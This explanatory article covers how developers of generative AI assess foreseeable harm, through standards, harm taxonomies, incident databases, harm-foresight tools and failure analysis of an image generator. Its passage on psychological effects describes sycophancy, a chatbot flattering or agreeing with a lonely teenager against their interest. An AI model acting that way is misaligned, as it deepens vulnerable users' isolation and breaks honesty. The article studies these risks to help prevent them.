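# How developers of generative AI assess foreseeable harm: dangerous advice, deliberate misuse, psychological effects and privacy

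## What counts as a foreseeable harm

Generative AI, which includes chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, is software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. In a harm assessment, the developer of such a product tries to work out who might get hurt, in what way, how badly and how often, then decides what to change before release and what to watch afterwards. Much of the vocabulary comes from product safety, the branch of engineering that deals with toys, power tools, cars and medical devices. Some of it comes from security, where the main worry is an attacker. People in the two fields share several words but sometimes use them differently.

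An invented case helps with the definitions. A company sells a general chatbot as an assistant for homework, writing and planning. A lonely fifteen-year-old starts using it for chemistry homework. By winter, the teenager talks to it most nights after everyone else at home has gone to bed, mainly about having no friends.

### Harm, hazard, risk and intended use

The usual starting point is ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, which two international standards bodies wrote for committees that draft safety standards. They confirmed it as current in July 2025. The guide defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability that the harm occurs with its severity.

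One hazard in the teenager's case is a chatbot that agrees with whatever the user says, including the belief that nobody could ever want to be their friend. The hazard leads to harm if the teenager drops out of the school orchestra, stops sleeping or self-injures. In the ISO/IEC scheme, the probability of harm depends on the person's exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs (such as a reply that confirms the belief) and whether anybody can avoid or limit the damage. At one in the morning, the exposure is long and no adult is around to step in. The same reply would carry less risk in a supervised classroom.

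The guide's definition of harm is too narrow for chatbots. In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) describe how system safety spread through the nuclear, aviation and similar industries between the 1950s and the 1980s and focused on physical damage, partly because it is easy to observe and measure. Psychological strain mattered mostly as a cause of accidents, as when a crowded cockpit display slows a pilot's reactions. Fearnley and colleagues want psychological harm to count in its own right. They would exclude systemic harms such as discrimination or the erosion of democratic norms, because they think existing safety methods could not handle them and safety engineers would be held responsible for every undesirable outcome.

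That worry about method is fair, but it leaves out harms that the law already covers. The EU's AI Act requires risk management for high-risk systems to cover fundamental rights as well as health and safety, as *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) explains. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) use a still broader definition, counting any outcome "negatively affecting people and their interests". A workable definition for generative AI, between these positions, is that harm is injury to a person's body, mind, property, privacy or rights, or to a group or institution.

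Intended use is the use for which the maker designs and describes the product. Under the AI Act's definitions, given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a system's intended purpose depends on the provider's promotional and sales materials as well as the manual. The teenager's late-night confidences are therefore intended use if the company in the example advertises its chatbot as someone to talk to when you can't sleep, but not if it advertises only homework help. Where a maker supplies no such information, ISO/IEC use "generally understood patterns of usage". This rule is useful when a maker describes its product as good for almost anything.

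The developer has to consider the teenager either way. Use outside the intended one still belongs in the assessment if it follows from readily predictable human behaviour, and ISO/IEC name children among the people whose behaviour counts. Confiding in software is hardly a surprise. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the users of AI companion apps in the tens of millions and report that a small share of them show patterns of increased loneliness and reduced social engagement. (Courts apply a test of foreseeability of their own in negligence cases.)

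### The steps of a risk assessment

ISO/IEC have the assessor first identify the likely users, including vulnerable ones, and others whom the product affects, then write down the intended use and the foreseeable misuse. For the chatbot, this means listing teenagers, people in distress and people who will never open the app, such as a classmate whose secrets a teenager types into it. Collier, Gruss and Abrahams, in *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, add that the assessor needs to know users' abilities and limits and the surroundings in which they will use the product. By that standard, "a tired fifteen-year-old, alone, at night, on a phone" is a better description than "adults and teenagers aged 13 and over".

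Developers then search for hazards, a step that Collier and colleagues count among the hardest. If developers miss a hazard, they won't estimate its risk or design a safeguard for it. They can study past incidents, work through the ways each part of a system can fail, or use red teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system behave harmfully.

For each hazard, the assessor then estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. Many assessors score both and multiply the scores. This makes hazards easy to rank, but it implicitly treats some very different harms as equal. On a ten-point scale, a very rare death (severity 10, likelihood 1) gets the same score as a trivial annoyance that happens all the time (severity 1, likelihood 10). Few people would consider the two equally serious, so the product of the scores is not enough to compare them.

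If the risk is too high, the developer reduces it. ISO/IEC put safer design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last, because guards can fail and people ignore instructions, whereas a change to the product itself is likely to keep working. For the chatbot, design could mean training the model not to flatter a despairing user. A guard could be a separate program that detects talk of suicide and brings up a helpline. Information could be a line under the text box saying that the chatbot makes mistakes, but a developer should try the other two measures before relying on it.

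ISO/IEC warn that a measure meant to reduce one risk can create another. A chatbot that cuts off every conversation about sadness may leave a teenager with nobody to talk to. A program that scans messages for signs of distress produces a record of who is distressed, and that record can leak.

Some risk always remains, and someone has to decide whether it is acceptable. ISO and IEC call a risk tolerable when people accept it in a given context "based on the current values of society", after weighing what is achievable, what the product is for and what safety costs. For generative AI, the developer makes this social judgment mostly alone. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating developers' decisions to accept a risk before release.

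The last step, post-market monitoring, comes after the product is on sale. The developer systematically collects evidence about harm in real use. In the European Commission's text of the AI Act, the purpose of this monitoring is to find out whether the provider must correct something at once. The developer uses what it learns to update the list of users and hazards, then repeats the assessment.

### Two meanings of "misuse"

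Product safety engineers use "misuse" as a neutral term. KAN's *Reasonably foreseeable misuse*, a German note on machinery safety, describes it as the expected use of a machine, which the manufacturer must consider alongside the intended use. Collier and colleagues trace it to misunderstandings, misread instructions and wrong assumptions about the product. Article 3(13) of the AI Act similarly defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The 2026 amendments did not change this wording, according to a copy of the consolidated text of 27 July in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*.

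The car industry has worked out the idea in more detail. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), a standard on automated and assisted driving, separates direct from indirect misuse. Direct misuse can trigger dangerous behaviour, as when a driver switches on a motorway function in town and the car does not react to a stop sign. Indirect misuse makes dangerous behaviour harder to control or its results worse, for example when a driver who should be supervising the car falls asleep. Both have rough counterparts in the teenager's use of a homework assistant. Asking it about medication may trigger a bad answer, and nobody catches that answer if the teenager hides the conversations from everyone.

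Much AI guidance uses "misuse" to mean deliberate use to cause harm. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline for developers of large general-purpose models, defines misuse risk as the risk that someone will deliberately misuse a model to cause harm. Its examples include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and sexual images of real people made without their consent. It does not cover accidental harm. Bengio and colleagues likewise have a separate category for malicious use. They put misleading advice under malfunctions and companion apps under "systemic risks".

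Developers can reasonably use a document about attackers, but they would be wrong to think that working through it deals with all misuse. The U.S. AI Safety Institute describes a threat profile with four entries: the malicious task, the person who might attempt it, the way that person would use the model, and the mechanism by which harm would follow. An assessor can't fill in the first entry for the teenager, because there is no malicious task. Testers who play an adversary write trick questions and disguised requests, and may never simulate a three-hour conversation with a polite, sad fifteen-year-old. A remedy that makes sense for an abuser, such as closing the account, might be cruel to the teenager.

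ISO's definition of misuse excludes any use intended to cause harm, and its summary of the standard puts cybersecurity threats and deliberate violations of the intended use outside the scope. Carmakers have a separate standard for attacks on a vehicle's security. An AI developer that borrowed the method for sleepy drivers without also adopting one for attackers would miss the person who wants to make a sexual image of a classmate.

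Intention does not divide the cases as neatly as these scopes suggest. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse*, a glossary entry from Serbia's standards body, ISS, notes that such misuse can be intentional or unintentional. A teenager who lies about their age, or presents a question about overdoses as a short story, breaks the rules on purpose but means no harm to anyone else. For medical devices, the Johner Institute, a consultancy, has a separate category of "abnormal use", which includes sabotage but also a hospital technician switching off a respirator's alarms because they keep going off. Some would call the technician's action entirely predictable. Article 3(13) does not exclude malicious use, so predictable abuse arguably falls within it.

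Foreseeable misuse is use of a product in a way its maker did not intend but that ordinary human behaviour leads us to expect, whether or not the user means harm. Deliberate misuse, which overlaps with it, is use by someone who wants to cause harm. An assessment needs to cover both, as well as the harm that arises when people use a product exactly as its maker intended, which neither term covers.

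### Dangerous advice, psychological effects and privacy

Dangerous advice and deliberate misuse belong together because the same answer can lead to either. The correct lethal dose of a painkiller may help a careful parent prevent an overdose, but it may endanger a teenager or help a poisoner. A wrong answer can also be dangerous, even when nobody intends harm.

Psychological effects include distress, worsened delusions and emotional reliance. Emotional reliance is attachment to a chatbot that displaces a user's relationships or duties, or harms their well-being. A common source of these effects is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when doing so is untruthful or against their interest.

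Privacy harm arises when personal information reaches people who should not have it, or when a company uses it in ways the person did not expect. The teenager's conversations contain health information, family quarrels and other people's secrets. An assessment can omit privacy only because of its scope. Bengio and colleagues covered privacy in their 2025 edition but left it out in 2026 to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities.

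The person harmed may not be the user. Li and colleagues examined 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI and found that most harmed someone other than the user. Such collections are shaped by press coverage and voluntary reporting, so the finding is weak evidence of how common each harm is, but it is good evidence that developers can't identify everyone at risk by considering only users.

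### Why generative AI strains the older methods

People use chatbots for help with tax returns, grief, recipes and chemistry, sometimes within one conversation. The U.S. AI Safety Institute points out that people apply general-purpose models in domains their developers never considered, which makes the possible misuses hard to anticipate. The first step of the assessment, describing users and uses, is therefore never quite complete, and its gaps carry over into every later step.

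Outputs also vary, because chatbots usually generate text with some randomness and small changes in a question can change the answer. One good reply is therefore weak evidence that the next will be good. Suppose testers run 1,000 simulated conversations with lonely teenagers and find no harmful reply. If the conversations are independent and resemble real ones, the testers can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000, since (1 − 0.003)^1000 is roughly 0.05. Over ten million real conversations, a rate just under that limit would mean nearly 30,000 harmful ones. It is also doubtful that the simulated conversations resemble real ones. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which results from tests before release do not reliably predict how a system performs in the world.

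One model may also be used in many products. The model behind the homework assistant might also run a talking toy, a therapy app and a bank's help desk. Its developer doesn't know who will talk to the toy, and the toymaker, who does, knows little about how the model was trained. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that the original developer consider, before release, the features that later products can reasonably be expected to add, such as access to tools. This helps, because a chatbot that can send messages on the teenager's behalf has hazards that the same model lacks when it can only write text.

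An assessment of one version of a model is only partial evidence about the next version. A toymaker can sell the same tested design for years, but developers of generative AI can replace the model behind a chatbot without the user installing anything, and a change meant to make replies warmer may also make them more flattering. The AI Act uses the term "substantial modification" for unplanned changes that affect a system's compliance or its intended purpose, but somebody still has to notice that a change was substantial.

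Interaction harm is probably hard for the older methods to detect mainly because it builds up over many exchanges, and no single answer need look dangerous. The chatbot's replies to the teenager may be kind and accurate on any given night, but after four months the teenager has stopped answering messages from the one friend who still wrote. A tester who reads the replies one at a time will pass them all. Incident records are likely to miss this harm too, since Li and colleagues note that the databases they used define an incident as a single event. To see such harm directly, a developer has to follow the same people's conversations over months, which means keeping and analysing some of their most private writing.

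## Anthropic's list of harms, compared with records of real incidents

Developers can search for hazards by working through a list of the kinds of harm a product might do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a short description of its list in *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025). The company already had a policy for catastrophic risks and wanted something broader that also covered fraud, disinformation and child safety.

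### Five dimensions and seven factors

Anthropic's staff consider five dimensions of harm: physical (effects on people's bodies), psychological (their mental health and thinking), economic (money and property), societal (communities and institutions) and individual autonomy (people's freedom to make their own decisions). For each dimension they consider seven factors: likelihood, scale, affected populations, duration, causality, technology contribution and mitigation feasibility.

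Anthropic does not define the factors, but most are easy to interpret. Suppose someone empties an older relative's bank account using a model that can operate a computer. Likelihood is the chance that somebody tries this and succeeds. Scale is the number of accounts emptied, and the affected population is probably older people who bank online. The duration is short if the bank refunds the money within a week and long if the savings are never recovered. Causality presumably means how directly the model's actions lead to the loss, and technology contribution means how much the model adds to what a thief with the password could do by hand. Mitigation is feasible if Anthropic can stop the theft without blocking people who want the model to pay their electricity bill.

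Anthropic's own example is also about computer use. Staff considered what types of software the model might operate and in what circumstances. They worried that unauthorised automation of banking platforms and other financial software could make fraud easier, and that communication tools could be used for phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money) and campaigns to influence particular groups. As a result, Anthropic set stricter thresholds for enforcement and began using hierarchical summarisation, in which software condenses records of use into summaries and then summarises the summaries. This lets the company look for abuse while keeping to its privacy standards.

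Anthropic's example sensibly moves from a feature to the software it can reach, then to the abuse and the safeguard. But the risks Anthropic names here all come from people who want to deceive or steal. The example omits accidental harm to users, such as a model misreading a screen and paying the wrong person. It also doesn't show the seven factors in use, and includes no estimate of how likely the fraud is or how many people it might reach.

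Without weights or thresholds, two careful assessors could reach opposite conclusions about whether a theft that ruins a single family is worse than a million slightly misleading messages. The seven factors don't include severity, which is half of the usual definition of risk, although Anthropic mentions it when describing how it chooses safeguards. Privacy is not one of the five dimensions. An assessor could file a leaked conversation under psychological, economic or autonomy impacts, but the list doesn't prompt assessors to look for leaks.

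Anthropic published no completed assessment either. The only result it gives, a 45 per cent drop in unnecessary refusals by one model, is mainly about helpfulness. Outsiders can't tell whether the scheme has ever delayed a release or changed a decision. The scheme is a reasonable checklist for starting a discussion, but weak evidence that any particular product is safe.

In 2025 Anthropic called the approach "still evolving" and promised to share more soon, but it does not seem to have published a revised version. Anthropic updated its Transparency Hub on 23 July 2026. In the passage on how it identifies risks, the company describes thresholds for catastrophic risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, and says it also studies areas including discrimination, child safety and election integrity. The passage does not mention the five dimensions or the seven factors.

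### NIST's twelve risks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, had published a longer list nine months before Anthropic's. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), in the volume on generative AI known as AI 600-1, defines twelve risks for organisations to use voluntarily:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
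- confabulation, meaning false content that a model presents with confidence
- dangerous, violent or hateful content, including encouragement to self-harm
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias and homogenisation
- human-AI configuration, which includes over-reliance and "emotional entanglement"
- information integrity, which includes disinformation
- information security
- intellectual property
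- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration, which covers data and parts from suppliers that nobody can trace or has properly vetted

Anthropic sorts harms by what they damage. NIST's headings mix outcomes, sources of harm and the things at risk, so they overlap, but they are more specific than Anthropic's and probably easier for a product team to use. A team working on the homework assistant would find the teenager's attachment to it under human-AI configuration and the secrets in the chat log under data privacy. NIST has no heading for financial loss, which Anthropic's economic dimension covers.

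In a footnote, NIST suggests one way of sorting the twelve into technical failures, misuse by humans "(or malicious use)" and effects on society. It puts human-AI configuration under misuse. A lonely fifteen-year-old who grows attached to a chatbot would thus share a group with people who spread disinformation, which could easily lead a team to think about bans when it should be thinking about design. (Data privacy appears in all three groups.)

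NIST included only risks for which it saw evidence in mid-2024 and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. But it does not estimate how often any of the twelve risks causes harm, so a developer needs records of real incidents to estimate that.

### What 499 incidents contained

Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built their list of harms from records of real incidents. They took reports from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, two public collections that rely on manual submission and review, and kept the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. Two researchers practised on a random tenth of the reports, coded the rest separately and met to settle disagreements. They assigned each incident up to two types of harm and up to two groups of people harmed, and recorded every failure that seemed to have contributed.

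When a report did not make clear whether anyone was harmed, the researchers assumed the worst case. For example, one chatbot convinced its user to have a dog put down, and the researchers coded the incident as if that decision had been wrong. The counts below therefore combine actual harm with possible harm. They add up to more than 499 because one incident could involve two harms.

| Category of harm | Count | Most frequent harm in the category |
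|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 178 | Impersonation or identity theft (108) |
| Political and economic | 106 | Political manipulation or interference (95) |
| Misinformation | 84 | Spreading false beliefs (68) |
| Societal and cultural | 80 | Swamping places meant for human work with AI material (26) |
| Reputational | 80 | Loss of confidence or trust (58) |
| Representation and toxicity | 71 | Toxic content (48) |
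| Psychological | 69 | Sexualisation (46) |
| Financial and business | 62 | Loss of money or earnings (52) |
| Privacy and security | 47 | Exclusion and cyberattacks (11 each) |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 14 | Erosion of due process (13) |
| Physical | 9 | Loss of life (5) |
| Environmental | 2 | Pollution and excessive energy use (1 each) |

A developer who prioritized harms by these counts would rank physical harm near the bottom, although five of its nine cases were deaths. Developers need to estimate frequency and severity separately, and a table like this can at most help them estimate frequency.

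Malicious use was the most common failure, with 198 incidents. Many involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos of real people. This helps explain why most of the incidents hurt somebody other than the user. In the autonomy category, all but one did. When users were harmed, the most common failure was a model presenting false information as fact.

Velázquez and colleagues had earlier found the reverse. In the 639 incidents they studied, which involved AI of all kinds, most of the harm fell on the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI. They may be right, but the methods also differed. Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify the reports, while the Carnegie Mellon researchers read them.

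Only six of the 499 incidents received the code for a developer's failure to anticipate a plausible use. News reports rarely reveal what a company considered before release, and a case coded as malicious use may be one that the company should have expected, so the low count is not evidence that developers foresaw the other 493.

### Incidents involving children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed, or could plausibly have harmed, somebody under 18. The incidents extend beyond generative AI and include TikTok's promotion of suicide content to vulnerable teenagers and a school weapons detector that mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, after which armed police handcuffed the student.

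They assigned each incident one category of harm to the individual child and one category of harm to the wider population. Among the harms to individuals, 475 concerned representation, dignity and social identity, including 316 cases of sexualisation and 131 of sexual exploitation. Another 409 were psychological, and the most common types were addiction or compulsive use (79) and self-harm (69). There were 135 harms to autonomy, 85 to physical health and 75 to privacy. The reports on 112 incidents did not support any category of individual harm.

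Li and colleagues found one case of addiction in 499 incidents. Children may well be more susceptible than adults, but differences between the two collections could also explain much of the gap. Of the 1,331 incidents in the children's study, 1,143 came from a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Li's team at Carnegie Mellon left that monitor out because it is compiled by software and defines incidents more broadly. The children's study also covers social media feeds, a familiar source of compulsive use, which are mostly outside the scope of Li's.

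The two papers also group harms differently, so their totals for "psychological harm" aren't comparable. Li and colleagues treated sexualisation as psychological harm, and it makes up two-thirds of that category. Jiao and colleagues put it under dignity. A fourteen-year-old died by suicide after talking for months to a companion on the Character.AI app, and Jiao and colleagues coded this as a physical harm because their codes follow the outcome.

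Jiao and colleagues conclude that harm to children is linked more often to how organisations deploy and govern AI than to defects in the models. They assigned 779 incidents to failures of deployment and context and 196 to the behaviour of the model. Two coders worked separately on a sample of 150 incidents, and their agreement on the type of failure was 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. By convention, firm conclusions need more than 0.80, and the researchers call their findings about failures provisional. They recorded only one main failure per incident. They also did not record whether the systems had passed any safety benchmark, so the data do not fully support the study's title.

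### Why slow harm rarely reaches a database

Jiao and colleagues warn that public reports favour sudden events that lawyers and reporters can easily use. A fake nude picture of a schoolgirl, for example, has a victim, a date and a file that her parents can show to the police or a journalist. A teenager who slowly loses touch with friends has no such moment to report, and may not think of the change as harm. Li and colleagues add that companies have little reason to publish problems they find in their own tests, and that students and employees often hide their use of AI.

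The distortion can reverse the ranking of two harms. Suppose, with invented figures, that fake sexual images hurt 1,000 people and a database records one case in ten, while emotional reliance hurts 100,000 people and the database records one case in 10,000. The database will hold 100 cases of fake images and 10 of reliance, although reliance hurt 100 times as many people.

In the longer preprint of their study, Li and colleagues suggest that some of the missing harms, such as addiction, isolation and weaker critical thinking, may fall mainly on users. If so, their finding that generative AI mostly hurts people other than users is partly a result of which harms people report.

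Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, drew up risk categories from five guides by three organisations, including the American Psychological Association, and then searched the same two databases that the Carnegie Mellon team had used for risks the experts had missed. Most of the 90 relevant incidents fitted the experts' categories. Kong's explanation is that reported incidents tend to be extreme cases, which experts have already thought of.

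The incidents were more useful for building tests. Kong had a language model use 13 of them, all about education, to write 65 requests that a chatbot should treat as unsafe when they come from a student, and added 65 harmless ones. Three versions of Llama Guard, a program that screens messages to chatbots, caught only about half of the unsafe requests. However, more than half of the unsafe requests were about cheating, which a filter built to catch violence or self-harm can reasonably let through.

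### Tools that help designers think of harms

Lists and databases of harms are useful only if they change what designers notice. Before *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), researchers had done little to test whether assessment forms do this. In that study, each classroom team filled in one of three well-known forms for an imaginary video chatbot, which was either general-purpose or designed to interview job applicants. The exercise suggested that such forms could help people imagine harms.

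Around the same time, researchers began to use language models to suggest harms. In 2023 Buçinca and colleagues introduced AHA!, which generated short stories about how an AI system's mistakes might affect different people. According to *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), such tools aim to broaden the range of consequences developers consider. They evaluated AHA! by interviewing specialists in responsible AI. Those interviews can show whether specialists like the stories, but they give little evidence of whether a product team would foresee more harms.

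*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) puts suggestions of this kind inside the tools designers already use to write prompts, the instructions that turn a general model into an application. If someone drafts a prompt for a therapy chatbot, a warning symbol appears. Clicking it brings up news articles about similar incidents. It also brings up possible uses, affected people and harms that a language model has generated, which the designer can edit or add to.

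A preliminary study with ten Google employees showed the need for such a tool. None of the six without expertise in responsible AI usually thought about harm when writing prompts, while three of the four experts did. In the main study, 42 people were better at identifying harms on their own after using Farsight. This is fairly good evidence that they learned something they could apply without the tool. However, the study covered only judgments made in a study session and did not follow the prototypes into use. A harm that looks likely to a designer may never happen.

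*ECHO*, by Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, asks the narrower question of which harms people associate with particular kinds of bias in an AI system. The researchers wrote 40 short scenarios by combining two settings (medical diagnosis and hiring), five biases and four parties, such as a patient or a developer. After an hour's lecture on bias and harm, 251 students at two European universities each read two scenarios and picked up to two harms from a fixed list. GPT-4 answered the same questions. The researchers then built a grid showing the harms that at least half of the respondents chose, or the most popular ones if no harm reached half. For example, 80 per cent thought a flawed diagnostic model would damage a patient's health and well-being.

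Each scenario had only about 16 responses, which limits the statistical analysis. Tantalaki and colleagues tested whether the choice of harms varied with the type of bias for each of the eight combinations of setting and party. They found strong evidence in one combination, patient groups in diagnosis. Four more met only the lenient threshold of p < 0.10, and the researchers present the analysis as exploratory. Students could not add harms to the list, which left out large-scale social harms, so ECHO records which of the listed harms students consider plausible. Tantalaki and colleagues did not test whether a design team with the grid would foresee more harms than a team without it.

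Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, returned to real incidents. A designer describes a new product, and RiskLens picks the five most relevant cases from a collection that has grown to 2,034. It compares the product with each incident on eight features, such as the type of technology, the field of use and the target users, and also compares the two written descriptions. The relevance score is

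σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + βₜs + b)

where each m is 1 if the product and the incident share a feature and 0 if they do not, and s measures how similar the descriptions are. The β values are weights that the system learned from examples, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1. A shared type of technology adds 1.178 to the total, while a shared way of interacting, such as voice, adds only 0.489. A language model then writes a scenario for the new product, rates its likelihood, harmfulness and urgency, and suggests safeguards.

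For a digital wallet, RiskLens retrieved an incident in which Character.AI users could see other people's private conversations. A simpler system that compared only the descriptions retrieved a dispute over the images used to train Adobe's image generator. OpenAI's GPT-4o, acting as judge, chose the RiskLens result in 212 of 246 such comparisons (86.2 per cent). But GPT-4o had also produced the relevance ratings used to train RiskLens, so RiskLens may partly have learned to match GPT-4o's judgements. It is reassuring that a human rater agreed with GPT-4o on 86 per cent of 50 comparisons, though the rater was one of the researchers.

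The user study had 21 participants, mostly graduate students and researchers with some experience of AI. Each drew a plan for assessing the risks of a product, spent time with RiskLens and revised the plan. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness, rigour and confidence. They also reported considering a broader range of risks (4.24 on average, on what appears to be a five-point scale), but were less sure that they had got better at setting priorities (3.52). There was no control group, and nobody independent rated the plans. People who have just spent up to two hours improving a plan will usually think it has improved, and these participants might have thought so after reading something else, such as a good newspaper article. The study suggests that participants listed more risks and felt more confident, but it does not establish that they became better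 at foreseeing harm.

Tang and colleagues could run a more demanding test, because their products date back to May 2023 and their incidents run to June 2026. They could give teams the original description of a product from 2023, let half of the teams use RiskLens, and compare each team's list of predicted harms with the incidents that followed. The score would still depend on which incidents were reported, so a team that correctly predicted emotional reliance might get no credit for it.

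## Failure and hazard analysis applied to an image generator

A developer can also search for hazards by starting from the product itself. Engineers use two methods to do this for aircraft, spacecraft and nuclear power stations. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they list the ways each part or step can fail. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a newer method from MIT, they map who controls what and look for decisions that could lead to harm.

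In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) tried both methods on text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions. This was one of the earliest attempts to apply every step of the two methods to generative AI. The researchers, from Google and McGill University, left the methods unchanged to see whether they would reveal social harm as well as technical faults.

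### Inputs and scope

People who carry out an FMEA or STPA usually work for the manufacturer and know the product well. Rismani's team had to gather that knowledge first. They held three 90-minute workshops with 15 professional artists from six countries, who described how they used image generators and what could go wrong. They also read the published research and interviewed eight people who had developed or evaluated such models or managed their release.

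They then chose three stages to analyse: preparing the training data, combining the image model with other models in a public demo, and using the demo. For the last stage, they imagined a filmmaker who needs pictures for a client's storyboard. The lead author did an FMEA and an STPA for each stage. Each analysis took 10 to 12 hours, so all six took 60 to 72 hours, not counting the workshops and interviews. Three co-authors commented on drafts.

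That is less than two weeks' work for one person, which most companies could fit in before a launch. But nobody on the team had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and the researchers present the results as a proof of concept. They also did not analyze the inside of the model, because its architecture is hard to divide into parts.

### FMEA in six steps

One of the study's examples is a filter that should remove sensitive information from the training data.

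1. The analyst lists the functions of a system or the steps of a process. Here, the step is to filter out records that contain sensitive data.
2. For each step, the analyst lists failure modes, the ways it can go wrong. The filter might not run, might miss some records or might remove too many.
3. The analyst describes the effect of each failure and scores its severity from 1 to 10. If the filter does not run, the model might reproduce somebody's sensitive data. The researchers gave this a 10.
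4. The analyst identifies the cause and scores how likely it is to occur. The cause here was that nobody had required the filtering, which scored 4.
5. The analyst identifies a control that would catch the failure and scores detection. A 1 means that the control is very likely to catch it and a 10 that it is very unlikely to. Developers would check before training that the filter had run, so this failure scored 2.
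6. The analyst multiplies the three scores and plans what to do, starting with the highest results.

The product is the risk priority number, or RPN:

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

It can range from 1 to 1,000. For the filter that did not run, it was 10 × 4 × 2 = 80.

### Why the risk priority number misleads

When the same filter removes too much data, the training set is too small. Rismani and colleagues scored this failure 8 for severity, 7 for occurrence and 2 for detection, which multiply to 112. A team that ranked failures by this combined score would therefore address a small dataset before a model trained on unfiltered sensitive data.

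Even with a detection score added, a deadly failure can get the same risk priority number (RPN) as a trivial one. In an invented example, a publisher uses an image generator for a guide to wild mushrooms and for birthday cards. Sometimes the generator draws a deadly mushroom that looks like an edible one. The publisher scores this failure 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence because it is rare, and 2 for detection because a botanist checks every picture. The generator also garbles the lettering on cards, which scores 4, 5 and 2. Multiplying the three scores gives each failure an RPN of 40.

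The scores are ordinal, which means they rank failures but do not measure the distances between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but it need not be twice as bad. Multiplying the scores treats them as though they were real quantities. If the publisher relabelled the top of the severity scale so that death scored 20 instead of 10, the harms would stay in the same order, but the mushroom's RPN would rise from 40 to 80 while the card's stayed at 40. The RPN is not measuring risk, because a change of labels can turn a tie into a ratio of two to one without changing the harms.

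The occurrence score has the same defect. Moving from 2 to 3 might mean that a failure has become ten times as common, but it raises the RPN by only 50%. A low detection score can also make a deadly failure look minor, even when detection depends on a botanist who is sometimes away. A safer rule is to review every failure with a very high severity score, whatever its RPN, and to use the RPN only as a rough guide to the rest.

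The severity scores can also reflect the wrong priorities. Using scales taken from the car industry, Rismani and colleagues gave a 7 to a demo that rejects harmless prompts and a 6 to one that lets inappropriate language through. Those scores make some sense as a measure of how well the product works for its user, but they are a doubtful measure of harm to other people.

Hospitals have a useful check on such judgements. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) describes an FMEA of lung radiotherapy at a British cancer centre. Seven people scored the failure modes separately, met to agree the scores, and compared their list with two years of reported incidents. Separate scoring at least shows where people disagree, and incident reports can reveal failures that nobody predicted.

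### STPA in four steps

In STPA, the analyst starts with losses, which are things that people affected by a system would not want to lose, and then identifies hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses. The method does not use scores. Rismani and colleagues drew up six losses from what the artists and developers valued: creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. The three hazards they named for the data stage were poorly matched text and images, harmful content, and too little diversity in the training set.

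None of the six losses is an injury, distress or a loss of privacy. The researchers linked harmful content to accessibility, quality and reputation, which poorly describe the harm to a patient whose medical photograph turns up in a generated picture. STPA lets analysts include any loss, so the gap probably comes from whom the team consulted. The workshops and interviews included artists and developers, but not people who might appear in the pictures without their consent.

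The analyst next draws the control structure, a diagram of who directs whom and what information comes back. For the data stage, a "responsible ML" team sets requirements for the product team, which designs the filters that act on the data and sets their thresholds.

The analyst goes through each control action in the diagram and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe:

- nobody takes the action when it is needed
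- somebody takes it when it causes a hazard
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
- it stops too soon or goes on too long

Setting the filtering requirements is one such action. It becomes unsafe if the requirements reach the product team too late for the team to build the filters. Rismani and colleagues linked this delay to all three hazards. Someone doing an FMEA of the filters could easily miss the delay, because each filter might work exactly as designed.

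Finally, the analyst works out loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe action might happen. In the demo, the product team adjusted the image model but never saw the results from the filter that checked finished pictures. The team could keep setting the wrong limits without knowing it. The analyst turns such findings into safety requirements. Here, the company could require that the product team receive the filter's results before each release.

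### What the analyses found

| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 | A filter for non-English text removes new English words |
| Combining models in a demo | 14 | 16 | New filters for prompts are not ready in time for the launch |
| A filmmaker using the demo | 11 | 9 | The filmmaker gives up after a few disappointing pictures |

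Each method produced 47 entries, but some problems appear under both, so the study found fewer than 94 distinct problems. The counts are also poor for comparing the methods or the stages, since they depend on how finely the analyst divides the work.

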